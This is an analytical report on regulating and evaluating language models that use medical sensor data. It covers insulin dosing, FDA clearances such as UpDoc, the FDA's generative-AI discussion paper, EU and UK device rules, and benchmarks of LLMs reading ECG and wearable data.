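The Diabetes Technology Network UK (DTN-UK), which supports health professionals working with diabetes devices, published *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* in January 2026. In it, Street writes that generic models such as ChatGPT and Grok "cannot safely provide" definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations. Street's reasons are that the models give widely varying carbohydrate estimates, misread images of glucose data, misstate the period the data cover, and have occasionally given dangerous advice, such as to freeze insulin. Street still accepts them as supplementary tools for a first carbohydrate estimate or for finding patterns in glucose data, and asks that someone carefully review and "sense check" any new dose or pump setting a model suggests. The statement is therefore milder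 than a ban on using general-purpose models for dosing, though people sometimes cite it as one.

In practice, the DTN-UK (2026) statement calls for human review, but it does not specify whether the reviewer should be a clinician or the person with diabetes. It presents its nine policy points as proposals. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* attributes stricter wording to DTN-UK, saying that generic models must never be used as "autonomous advisory calculators" for insulin delivery, but those words are not in the statement.

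There is some support for the stricter rule. When Diabettech gave five models a week of glucose and pump data and asked for settings, the proposals mostly reflected the models' training data rather than the user's records. A strict ban would also still allow plenty of automation. For example, it would not affect the purpose-built app described in *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from NICE, England's health-guidance body. The app adjusts insulin doses weekly without a professional's approval.

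It is hard to define where dosing begins. To calculate the insulin dose for a meal, a person divides the grams of carbohydrate by the number of grams that one unit covers. If one unit covers 10 grams, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. If a chatbot estimates that the meal contains 90 grams, the person takes 9 units. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the 3 extra units lower it by about 150 mg/dL. The chatbot has determined the dose without recommending one. A dosing ban that permits carbohydrate estimates would leave much of the danger in place, but forbidding them would remove a use that DTN-UK considers potentially helpful.

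Requiring a person to approve every action comes closest to what Marcus asked for. It would rule out the hidden mode in LoopInsights that applies a model's changes automatically, and stop controllers such as DiabAgent from dosing patients on their own. The model could still propose anything.

The main difficulty with requiring a human decision is that some useful actions happen too often for anyone to approve each one. A controller that reconsiders the insulin dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, about a third of them while the person is asleep. Automatic insulin delivery has been valuable partly because it spares people this work. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026), a review of the technology, reports that commercial systems improve glucose control and describes their remaining dependence on users, who must still announce meals, as a limitation.

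Critics fairly reply that those results come from conventional controllers and don't show that a language model would be reliable. A designer could let conventional code make the decisions needed every five minutes and ask the person to approve only the settings a model proposes. That is workable, but each approval matters a great deal because the setting affects every later dose.

High approval rates are also hard to interpret. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports six-month randomised data in which AI recommendations on insulin doses led to glucose control comparable to that of endocrinologists. Clinicians accepted up to 97% of the recommendations, which could reflect excellent advice or clinicians who had stopped checking it closely. The acceptance rate alone cannot show which, though the glucose results favour the first explanation for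 that system.

Cummings, an engineering researcher at George Mason University, wrote the moratorium proposal about weapons, for the position-paper track of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. The paper extends the proposal to any "safety-critical" system, defined as one that can directly or indirectly cause human injury or death. An insulin pump clearly qualifies. The tool that comments on clinicians' notes in Kenya also qualifies because the definition includes indirect harm, even though a clinician makes every decision there.

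Cummings goes further than Marcus and doubts that supervision works under pressure. Operators who receive a lot of false information in little time become overloaded, and may then follow the machine without question. This is a serious problem for someone who has seconds to judge a target, but less so for someone who has time to consider a proposed pump setting or can ask a nurse about it next week. The argument therefore applies well to a cardiac alarm but rather badly to slow decisions about treatment.

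The moratorium would end once researchers could reliably predict hallucinations and developers had access to real-world test facilities. Cummings considers it impossible to eliminate hallucinations, but predicting them would be enough to take precautions. For example, if a car's vision system tended to detect objects that weren't there in the shadows of tunnels, the car could turn up its headlights in tunnels.

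Cummings also presents the best objection to the proposal, which is that systems of this kind cannot mature without exposure to the real world. Cummings gives phantom braking as an example. A ban on use could prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. In response, Cummings proposes that government and industry jointly fund test ranges where developers can create rare conditions under control.

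Unlike weapons research, medicine already has a way to test unproven treatments on people under controlled conditions. Patients can consent to a trial, clinicians can watch the readings, and an independent committee can stop the study. If the moratorium allowed such trials of a language model that doses insulin, it would work much like the ordinary requirement to test a medical device before selling it. If it banned them, the model's failures with real patients would remain unknown until someone discovered them outside a trial, probably people who build their own systems at home.

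## The case for approving each use, and what the law allows now

Because medical devices can help or injure people, a manufacturer states what a device is for and tests it for that use, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough to allow its sale for that purpose. Some people would apply the same procedure to language models, deciding separately for each use whether a model should act on sensor data. A regulator might approve a model to explain last week's glucose readings but not to set tonight's insulin dose.

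Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gave an early version of this view in 2024. He pointed out that people make mistakes too, and expected years of certification before such systems came into use. A regulator therefore has to compare a model's mistakes with the ones patients would suffer without it, and has to do so separately for each job.

The forecast about certification was only partly right. OpenAI and Google both launched their health chatbots without first having them reviewed as medical devices. The forecast has been more accurate for treatment, since the FDA has not publicly cleared any language model to choose insulin doses. Certification applies only to products that the law counts as medical devices, and a company has some control over whether its product counts as one.

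### Where information becomes a medical device

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its purpose. It is one if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded from that definition programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. It also excluded some decision support software for health professionals, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

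The exclusion for decision support covers little software that uses sensor data, because it leaves out software that analyses a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as ordinary medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A program that suggests treatments to a doctor from laboratory results may therefore escape review, then lose the exclusion once its developer adds the monitor's readings. The exclusion also covers only advice to professionals, so software that gives treatment advice to patients does not qualify.

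The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on decision support in January 2026. HBW Insight's *Makary Touts ‘AI Revolution,’ Announces Guidance Docs On Wellness Products* describes the aim as helping AI products that pose a low risk to patients reach the market. But the updates could not change the 2016 statute, and the wellness guidance still covers only low-risk products that their makers intend for general wellness.

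Two products that use glucose sensors show roughly where the line falls. The weekly tips on diet, exercise and sleep in Dexcom's Stelo app should count as wellness advice, as long as they only encourage healthy habits and Dexcom does not offer them as treatment for a disease. An app called MODI, by contrast, uses CGM and insulin data to recommend insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes, and it did need clearance. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announced that clearance in September. (The company doesn't mention a language model.)

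The weakness of a rule based on intended purpose is that a general chatbot can do far more than its maker says it is for. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT's health feature for diagnosis or treatment, but a user who has connected their glucose records can still ask, "how much insulin should I take?" The safety of the answer depends on the model and OpenAI's safeguards, and no device reviewer has tested either for insulin dosing.

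### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

In June 2026, the company UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its prescription app, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA granted the clearance in December 2025. UpDoc described the app as the first medical-device software to use "patient-facing large language models".

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. UpDoc compared its app with d-Nav, the insulin app NICE described in 2022. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, much faster than the years Schneier expected. The agency classified the app as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation headed "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator".

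According to the FDA's (2025) clearance letter and summary, a clinician first sets up the app with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter or CGM can also supply readings. The software then calculates the next dose "based solely on" the clinician's protocol and gives the patient the instruction.

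Several limits apply to that calculation. By default, no adjustment may exceed 20%, though the clinician can change this. Increases come three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. LoopInsights, the home-built tool that proposes pump settings, also limits each change to 20%, but UpDoc's clinician sets a maximum dose as well, so repeated small increases cannot continue indefinitely.

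The FDA's public documents on the app do not use the term "language model" and refer only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)". In June, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, cautioned that UpDoc's announcement might concern a newer clearance. Two law firms connect the announcement to the December clearance. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that handles the dosing. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* expects clinical AI to keep supporting clinicians, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine.

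(MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported after the FDA's August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That conflicts with UpDoc's claim, unless one counts only the dose calculator as the regulated part.)

Keeping the model away from the dose calculation removes one danger, but the dose can still be wrong if the model supplies a wrong reading. Suppose a clinician's plan raises the dose by 10% whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient taking 20 units has readings of 118, 122 and 126, which average 122, so the dose should stay the same. If the model records the last reading as 162, the average becomes 134, and the algorithm correctly follows the plan and raises the dose to 22 units.

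The limits keep this error fairly small. A missed symptom could matter more, because the app can lock only if the conversation service has recorded the symptom. Innolitics says the central safety question is "Will the model extract and route the right facts?" The public documents contain no figure for how often the model fails to do this.

UpDoc did not test the app's effect on patients' health for its FDA application. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that "no clinical testing was performed". The agency relied on software documentation and on studies in which patients and clinicians operated the app safely. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin, which ran from 2021 to 2022, but that trial tested an earlier voice system, so it can't establish how often a later language model misrecognises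 speech.

The FDA also approved a list of changes that UpDoc may make without applying again. The company may add new insulins, languages, ways of entering data and carbohydrate counting, as long as every change keeps "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. This permission would not cover a version in which the language model chose the dose.

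UpDoc's clearance therefore shows that a company can quickly get a conversational system built around a fixed dosing rule through an ordinary review. It is not evidence that a language model can dose insulin safely, because no language model set the doses.

The FDA does not require a clinician to approve every dose. DreaMed Diabetes says MODI needs no clinician to configure the initial settings or approve individual recommendations, although the patient still decides whether to inject. The FDA has also cleared the iLet Dosing Decision Software, which works with a CGM and an insulin pump to deliver insulin automatically. US law already allows software to act alone if its maker can show that it is safe and effective enough. Language models are harder to assess because their outputs vary and people can ask them nearly anything.

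In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

### Two measures of risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the wider problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. Generative AI systems, which include language models, produce new text, images or other content. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas fit its current legal powers.

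Its starting point is a chart with one axis for activity, meaning how independently a function acts, and another for consequence, meaning how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the activity axis: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. An estimate of someone's future heart risk belongs in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care belongs in the second.

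Advice alone can rank as high-risk. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA ranks advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk, but advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high-risk. Among fully autonomous systems, it ranks one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a wrong decision could be far worse.

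The FDA has not placed any of the following three uses on its chart. The positions in the table follow from its examples.

| Use of sensor data | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suggests a brisk walk because the user missed a workout | Directs an action, mildly | Limited for most people |
| LoopInsights proposes a new overnight insulin rate and the user confirms it | Directs an action | Severe |
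| A controller such as DiabAgent chooses and delivers insulin doses | Fully autonomous | Severe |

The risk of suggesting a walk depends on who receives the suggestion. Exercise lowers glucose, so a brisk walk soon after a full dinner dose of insulin can cause hypoglycaemia. The same message therefore ranks much higher on the consequence axis for a user who takes insulin. To keep its coach in the low-risk corner, a company would have to find out which users take insulin, or exclude them.

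LoopInsights does not fit neatly on the activity axis, because the patient confirms each change, while the FDA's category for supervised action requires a health professional. Its hidden developer mode, which applies changes automatically, would make it fully autonomous without any change to the language model. A regulator who tested only the model would miss this, so it makes sense that the FDA, according to Innolitics, has in mind an evaluation of the final product as users receive it.

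Conversations are also difficult to assess because a chat may begin with a general question about sleep and end with advice to skip a dose. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA may assess risk over whole realistic conversations. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as saying that adding "talk to your doctor" does not excuse a directive answer, while Mondaq says the agency is still considering this. Innolitics's position seems stronger on substance, because someone who reads "take 9 units, but talk to your doctor" at dinner has still been told what dose to take.

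*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the chart with the usual method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, the activity axis stands in for probability, because errors are more likely to cause harm when fewer people can stop them. The substitute is rough, since an autonomous system that errs once in a million doses may be safer than an adviser that errs once in fifty, even if a person reviews the advice. Regulators can use the chart to decide how much evidence to demand, but they need testing to find the error rate.

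The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the chart would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes this gap and adds that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices or how the chart relates to the existing device classes. A company could place its glucose chatbot on both axes and still not know whether it needed to apply to the FDA.

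### Examining software as one examines a doctor

A generative AI system that accepts any question has too many possible inputs to test, so the FDA is considering an approach similar to the one used to license doctors. Examiners test only a sample of what a medical student knows, supervisors watch the student work, and a licensing body relies on both.

The first stage would be a set of standard tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten areas, and several bear directly on sensor data:

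- Handling of numbers, including unit conversions and implausible values.
- Consistency when testers repeat a question or reword it.
- Performance across groups of users, including people with different accents.
- Recognition of emergencies, where sending everybody to hospital also counts as a failure.
- For agents, recognition of errors in the tools they use and a human check before irreversible actions.

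The test across groups addresses part of Bryson's worry about discrimination, because an examiner who tests a model on meals from many cuisines could find that it misjudges some of them.

Evidence from clinical settings would come next. The FDA describes five methods: running the system on past patients' data, running it alongside real care without showing staff its outputs, testing it with actors who play patients, having clinicians judge how it handles real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows what happens. Only some devices would need a prospective study.

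Running a system silently alongside care would suit a model that explains ECGs, because a cardiologist can later check each explanation against the same trace. Silent running is much less informative for an insulin controller. If the silent model would have given 2 units at midnight and the real pump gave 1, every later glucose reading reflects the 1 unit. Researchers can see that the model disagreed with the pump, but they need a simulator or a trial to find out what the model's dose would have done.

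The comparison with doctors also has a weak point, because a language model's abilities are more uneven than a person's. Someone who can explain what a heartbeat looks like on an ECG can usually point to one. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a good description of the spike a heartbeat makes, but it could not reliably find the spikes in a list of numbers. Human abilities tend to come together in familiar combinations, so examiners can infer a lot about a person from a sample of answers. For a language model, a regulator would have to test the actual task on real sensor data and give less weight to good marks in medical knowledge.

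For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". This is close to Schneier's point that people make mistakes too. But a device that performs as well as clinicians on average could still pose a greater risk, because different clinicians make different mistakes, while a flaw in one model can affect every patient who uses it on the same night.

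### Learning after approval

The most disputed idea is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering this. Manufacturers might repeat the standard tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for performance drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

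Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of people, months before anyone buys it, and may bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells this kind of work to device companies, so it has an interest here, but its point about the limits of a single early study is sound. Cummings made much the same point with phantom braking.

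The trade also moves some of the risk from investors to patients. Monitoring detects a dangerous error only after the system has made it, and only if somebody recognises it. A person who wakes with low glucose may blame dinner rather than the insulin controller. The trade looks reasonable for a fitness coach, but it would be hard to justify for an insulin controller without strong evidence beforehand and a way to switch the model off quickly. Even then, a rare failure might take a very large number of doses to show up.

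Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through. Earlier guidance allowed the agency to accept some uncertainty before approval and address it with data collected afterward, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to do so.

Language models can also change after testing in a way that conventional device software mostly doesn't, because the device company often rents its model from another company, which can change it at any time. An insulin app could pass every test on Monday and be running on a different model on Friday, even though its developers had changed nothing. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and manage such updates. Contracts could require advance notice, and a maker could insist on keeping the tested version. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a standard test every night, which would catch a large change in performance fairly quickly, but only on the kinds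 of cases included in the test.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would describe the model's design, training data and known medical failures, and promise to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The agency recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

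The public record does not identify UpDoc's language model or its version, and the list of pre-approved changes does not mention replacing the model. Under the general rule in the FDA's clearance letter, UpDoc must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company first judges whether a change meets that standard, and patients cannot check its judgement.

### The replies to the FDA

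The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, which offered competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging a device by its independence and by the consequences of its errors. It wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It also warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

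The Chamber's request would keep the present boundary and the gap between a wellness chatbot's intended purpose and what people ask it. Narrow rules spare harmless products a costly review. But if a company can avoid the rules by describing its product as wellness, the quality of the tests under those rules matters less.

Commentators also disagree about whether the FDA could adopt its ideas under current law. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before approval fit existing procedures, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach as a whole would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. Lenz also complains that the FDA's paper does not discuss how a manufacturer should specify what a system with variable outputs should do, though no one can set a pass mark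 without that specification.

The FDA probably won't issue new rules soon. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington notes that the agency's previous effort on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and produced its main guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy by clearing individual products. If that happens again, its decisions on the next few applications may shape policy more than the 500 comments do.

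One possible test case is a glucose-prediction feature that Welldoc, a digital health company, submitted in January 2026 and described as a generative AI model. It would use CGM data to predict glucose up to two hours ahead for people with type 2 diabetes who do not take insulin, and coach them on habits. Excluding insulin users keeps the likely harm from a wrong prediction fairly low, and the app would only inform and advise. This is a sensible place to begin, though success would provide little evidence about insulin dosing.

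### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU classifies medical software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under rules that have applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions usually falls into at least class IIa, which requires an outside assessor. It falls into class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The rules also list closed-loop systems as an example of class III treatment devices, so a language model that controlled an insulin pump would face the strictest review.

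The EU's AI Act will add duties, including human oversight, for AI in devices that an outside assessor must review. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

Great Britain still relies on regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU law and put much medical software in class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stronger duties to monitor devices on sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so a company could need an outside assessor to sell a glucose-advice app in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

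## Can language models read sensor signals?

Supporters, critics and regulators all need to know how well a language model can read a signal, meaning how correctly it answers questions about what a recording contains. Good marks in medical exams are not enough to show this. If an exam question describes an ECG as "irregular, with no P waves", the hardest part of the reading has been done for the model. A heart monitor supplies only voltages, so the model would have to find those features itself.

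### From a heartbeat to a list of tokens

Language models read text in units that already have meaning. The word "irregular", for example, means much the same in a textbook as in a nurse's note. A single voltage reading means almost nothing without the readings around it. Han and colleagues explain that the useful information in a medical signal lies in the shapes and timing of the waves, the relations between channels and the differences between patients.

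The made-up list below covers about a quarter of a second of one ECG lead, sampled 72 times a second as in the Penetrative AI experiment. A value of 100 stands for one millivolt.

3, 2, 8, 13, 9, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, −9, 64, 118, 31, −24, −6, 1, 2

The 118 is the R-peak, and the small rise to 13 before it is the P wave, which comes from the heart's upper chambers. Software first cuts this line into tokens. It may keep "118" whole or split it into "11" and "8", and the commas and minus signs use up tokens too.

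Finding the largest number is fairly easy. Working out when it occurred is harder, because the entries carry no time stamps. Suppose the next R-peak comes 60 readings later. The heart rate is then

rate = 60 × readings per second ÷ readings between peaks

or 60 × 72 ÷ 60, which is 72 beats a minute. A model that loses count and places the second peak after 54 readings gets 80. The list also doesn't contain the sampling rate, so a developer has to state it in the prompt. At 36 readings a second, the same numbers would describe a heart beating only 36 times a minute.

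Scale is also a problem. After the spike, the trace normally returns to its baseline, and if it stays 0.1 millivolts above that level, the patient may be having a heart attack. In this list, that shift would be 10 units, smaller than the P wave, so coarse rounding would erase it. A cardiologist would also check whether the same shift appears in neighbouring leads. To do the same, a model working from numbers has to match the fourteenth entry in one list with the fourteenth in eleven others.

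These problems get worse as recordings get longer. In the Penetrative AI experiment, ten seconds of one downsampled ECG lead took about 5,100 tokens, or roughly seven per reading. At that rate, an hour of the same signal would take 1.8 million tokens, and ten seconds of a standard twelve-lead ECG at full resolution would take more than 400,000.

A picture of the trace preserves its shape and needs much less space. But the model must work out voltages and times from the grid behind the line, and it may lose small features if software shrinks the image. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between fast signals and the way text and image models divide up their input. It reports that general medical models usually read waveforms less well than networks trained on ECGs.

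The task is still possible for a language model. A model can count by writing out its steps, and GPT-4 found heartbeats in a list once its prompt contained a procedure and a worked example.

### What current models score

Models did very badly in the most demanding recent test on heart recordings. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used records from a Shanghai hospital to build 2,263 tasks, ranging from writing admission notes to planning treatment. It tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For the ECG task, each model received an image of the trace with a little clinical background and had to name the rhythm and the main abnormalities without a calculator or other tools.

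Cardiologists broke each reference answer into separate findings. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends mostly on the share of those findings in the model's answer, and partly on a rating of the answer's overall clinical quality. On ECGs, the seven models averaged 17.25 and the best scored 20.15. The two parts of the score were less than two points apart, so the answers must have contained about one in six of the expected findings.

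ECG reading had the lowest average of the 13 kinds of task. The same models did well, averaging 86.38, at organizing written reports of laboratory tests and scans into a record.

Unusually, the models' ECG answers scored low on both overall quality and the share of required points they contained. Their answers on emergency treatment scored about 87 for overall quality but contained only 35% of the required points, so they looked much better than they were. The ECG failures may be slightly safer, since a clinician is more likely to notice an answer that looks wrong.

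The seven models tested on CardioBench scored within a narrow range on ECGs, and neither cardiologists nor conventional ECG software took the same test, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from strict marking. Li, Bian and colleagues want an audit of the ethics questions, on which the models averaged 17%, when guessing among the five options would average 20%. The ECGs were images, so the test provides no evidence about models that receive the voltages.

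Earlier studies are often less informative than their conclusions suggest. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *An Electrocardiogram Multi-task Benchmark with Comprehensive Evaluations and Insightful Findings*, compared seven models on a public collection of 800,035 ECGs. The models had to estimate the patient's age and the time between heartbeats, and identify the patient's sex, abnormal potassium levels and 15 categories of diagnosis. The researchers concluded that applying language models directly to ECGs is "infeasible".

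Only two of the seven were language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. The researchers gave them prompts containing features computed from each ECG, not the signal itself. Even after further training on the task, the two models misjudged the time between heartbeats by about 820 (presumably milliseconds) on average, and the patient's age by about 62 years.

Those errors are suspiciously large. Answering zero every time would give an average error equal to the average true value, and 820 milliseconds between beats (73 beats a minute) and an age of 62 are both plausible averages for hospital patients. The models, or the program that extracted numbers from their output, probably returned something close to zero. The specialised networks made almost the same errors before training. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can read an ECG, and it provides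 no evidence about current models.

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of current models and uses slower data. It contains 4,084 questions about the records of 200 real users of wearable devices, each with up to 500 days of heart rate, sleep, activity and stress measurements. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%. About two-thirds of the questions require calculation, such as finding an unusual week or the two measurements that rise and fall together most closely. The others ask what a pattern implies for the user's health.

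The device's software computes 16 figures a day, so a full record of 500 days holds 8,000 numbers, more than a ten-second ECG lead. Because the software has already processed the signal into daily figures, this tests whether a model can read long tables, not waveforms.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%. All of the 14 models except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the health questions than on the calculations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4% on the calculations.

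One comparison shows how a model can appear to read data that it is mostly guessing. Lee and colleagues picked out questions about how strongly two measurements were linked. Some pairs have an obvious link, such as steps and calories burned in activity. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress, were just as strongly linked in the user's data, but a model could find that out only from the numbers. GPT-5.4 got 63% of the obvious pairs right and 15% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% and 94%. (There were few questions of the second kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

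General knowledge is useful when a patient is typical. But a model that relies on it will do worst with patients whose bodies behave unusually, and those patients most need someone to examine their data.

Lee and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the data in different forms.

| What GPT-5.4 received | All questions | Calculations | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in rows of text | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
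| Numbers in a formatted table | 49.9% | 43.8% | 62.2% |
| Formatted table and summary statistics | 51.9% | 46.7% | 62.4% |
| A separate plot for each measurement | 36.6% | 25.9% | 58.2% |
| Rows of text and the ability to run Python code | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |

Letting the model run code was the only change that raised the score substantially. Rearranging the numbers made almost no difference, adding a plot to them didn't help, and replacing them with plots made the results much worse.

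### Summarising the signal first

The oldest solution is to have ordinary software measure the signal. For an ECG, a program finds the R-peaks, computes the heart rate and perhaps the widths of the waves, and writes the results as a line of text. The language model uses that line and the person's question to produce an explanation or an estimate. The model doesn't have to count readings, and a ten-second recording takes up a few dozen tokens instead of thousands.

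Summary statistics add little when the model also has the numbers. In the WearableQA test, adding them to a table raised GPT-5.4's score by two points. A minimum and a maximum don't help answer a question about how two measurements moved together, because nobody computed the relationship between them beforehand.

The best format for glucose data depends on the rest of the prompt. When Apicella and colleagues took the best result for each family of models, it most often came from a list of labelled statistics. But the bare glucose history became more competitive when the prompt included a few solved examples, perhaps because the examples showed the model which features of the history mattered.

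A prompt can also combine a summary with part of the signal. In *HybridSense-LLM*, Yu and Masum (2026) asked three older language models to estimate 16 Fitbit wearers' own reports of how stressed, tired, rested and ready for activity they felt. One prompt contained only statistics, such as the average and spread of the heart rate, and the other added short stretches of the original readings. The extra readings improved the estimates of readiness, but Yu and Masum do not claim an improvement across all four measures.

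Those estimates may not be based mainly on the sensor data. Yu and Masum included the wearers' own daily mood scores in the prompt, and statistics about mood ranked among the strongest predictors for all four measures. A person who reports feeling low is also quite likely to report feeling tired.

The main weakness of a summary is that someone must choose its contents before knowing what will matter. Suppose a heart monitor records six gaps between one patient's beats, each lasting 0.83 seconds, while another patient's gaps last 0.6, 1.1, 0.7, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.1 seconds. Each set adds up to about five seconds, so software would report a heart rate of 72 for both patients. The first patient's rhythm is regular, but the second's is irregular, as in atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke. A model that receives only "heart rate 72/min" cannot tell the two rhythms apart.

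A developer could add a measure of irregularity, which would fix this example but not other omissions nobody had anticipated. *SignalMC-MED* (Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a good set of measurements leaves out. It compared conventional measurements with seven networks trained on signals, none of them chatbots, using ten-minute heart and pulse recordings from 22,256 emergency visits. In each case, a simple statistical model used the measurements or the network's output to make 20 kinds of prediction.

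The conventional measurements did best at identifying earlier diagnoses from the ECG, with an average score of 0.748 against 0.729 for the best network. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measurements did worse than the best network at identifying the patient's sex, scoring 0.652 against 0.796. The waveform evidently contains information about sex that the measurements miss. A text summary of the same recording may therefore be sufficient for one purpose and poor for another.

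Summaries also carry over any mistakes made by the software that produces them. If the software counts a muscle twitch as a heartbeat, the model receives a wrong heart rate without the raw signal that might have revealed the error.

### Attaching a signal encoder

With a signal encoder, developers do not need to choose the measurements by hand. They first train a separate network on many recordings, often without labels. A common method is to hide part of each signal and train the network to fill it in, which requires it to learn regularities such as the usual shape of a heartbeat. Another is to train it to match recordings that belong together.

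The trained encoder converts a stretch of signal into a list of numbers called an embedding. Language models also convert each text token into an embedding, so developers can train a connecting layer that puts the signal's embeddings into a form the language model can process alongside a question. They then train the combined model on recordings paired with written reports or with questions and answers. The combined model produces ordinary text, such as a description of the rhythm.

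Khan and colleagues list ECG-LM, PULSE and GEM among the models that combine ECGs with language, and Han and colleagues mention SensorLM, which does something similar for wearable sensors. An encoder processes the signal, and the language model relates the result to the patient's history and to medical guidelines. Khan and colleagues consider this approach more effective than having a general model interpret the waveform.

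There is evidence that training on signals helps. Apicella and colleagues compared general-purpose models working from prompts with Gluco-LLM, which leaves a language model unchanged but adds trained components that convert glucose readings into the model's internal form and its output into a forecast. Gluco-LLM generally predicted future glucose levels more accurately, although the general-purpose models remained competitive in some conditions.

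In the study by Xu, Lu and colleagues, three of the five networks trained on signals also did much better than the two language models on most tasks after further training. The three networks' average errors in estimating the time between heartbeats fell to between 141 and 147 milliseconds, compared with about 820 for the language models. The other two networks, TimesNet and DLinear, still had average errors of 304 and 786. Even the best result is poor. If the true gap is 816 milliseconds, an error of 141 turns a heart rate of 74 beats per minute into 63 or 89. Xu, Lu and colleagues calculated the correct answer directly from the signal with ordinary software.

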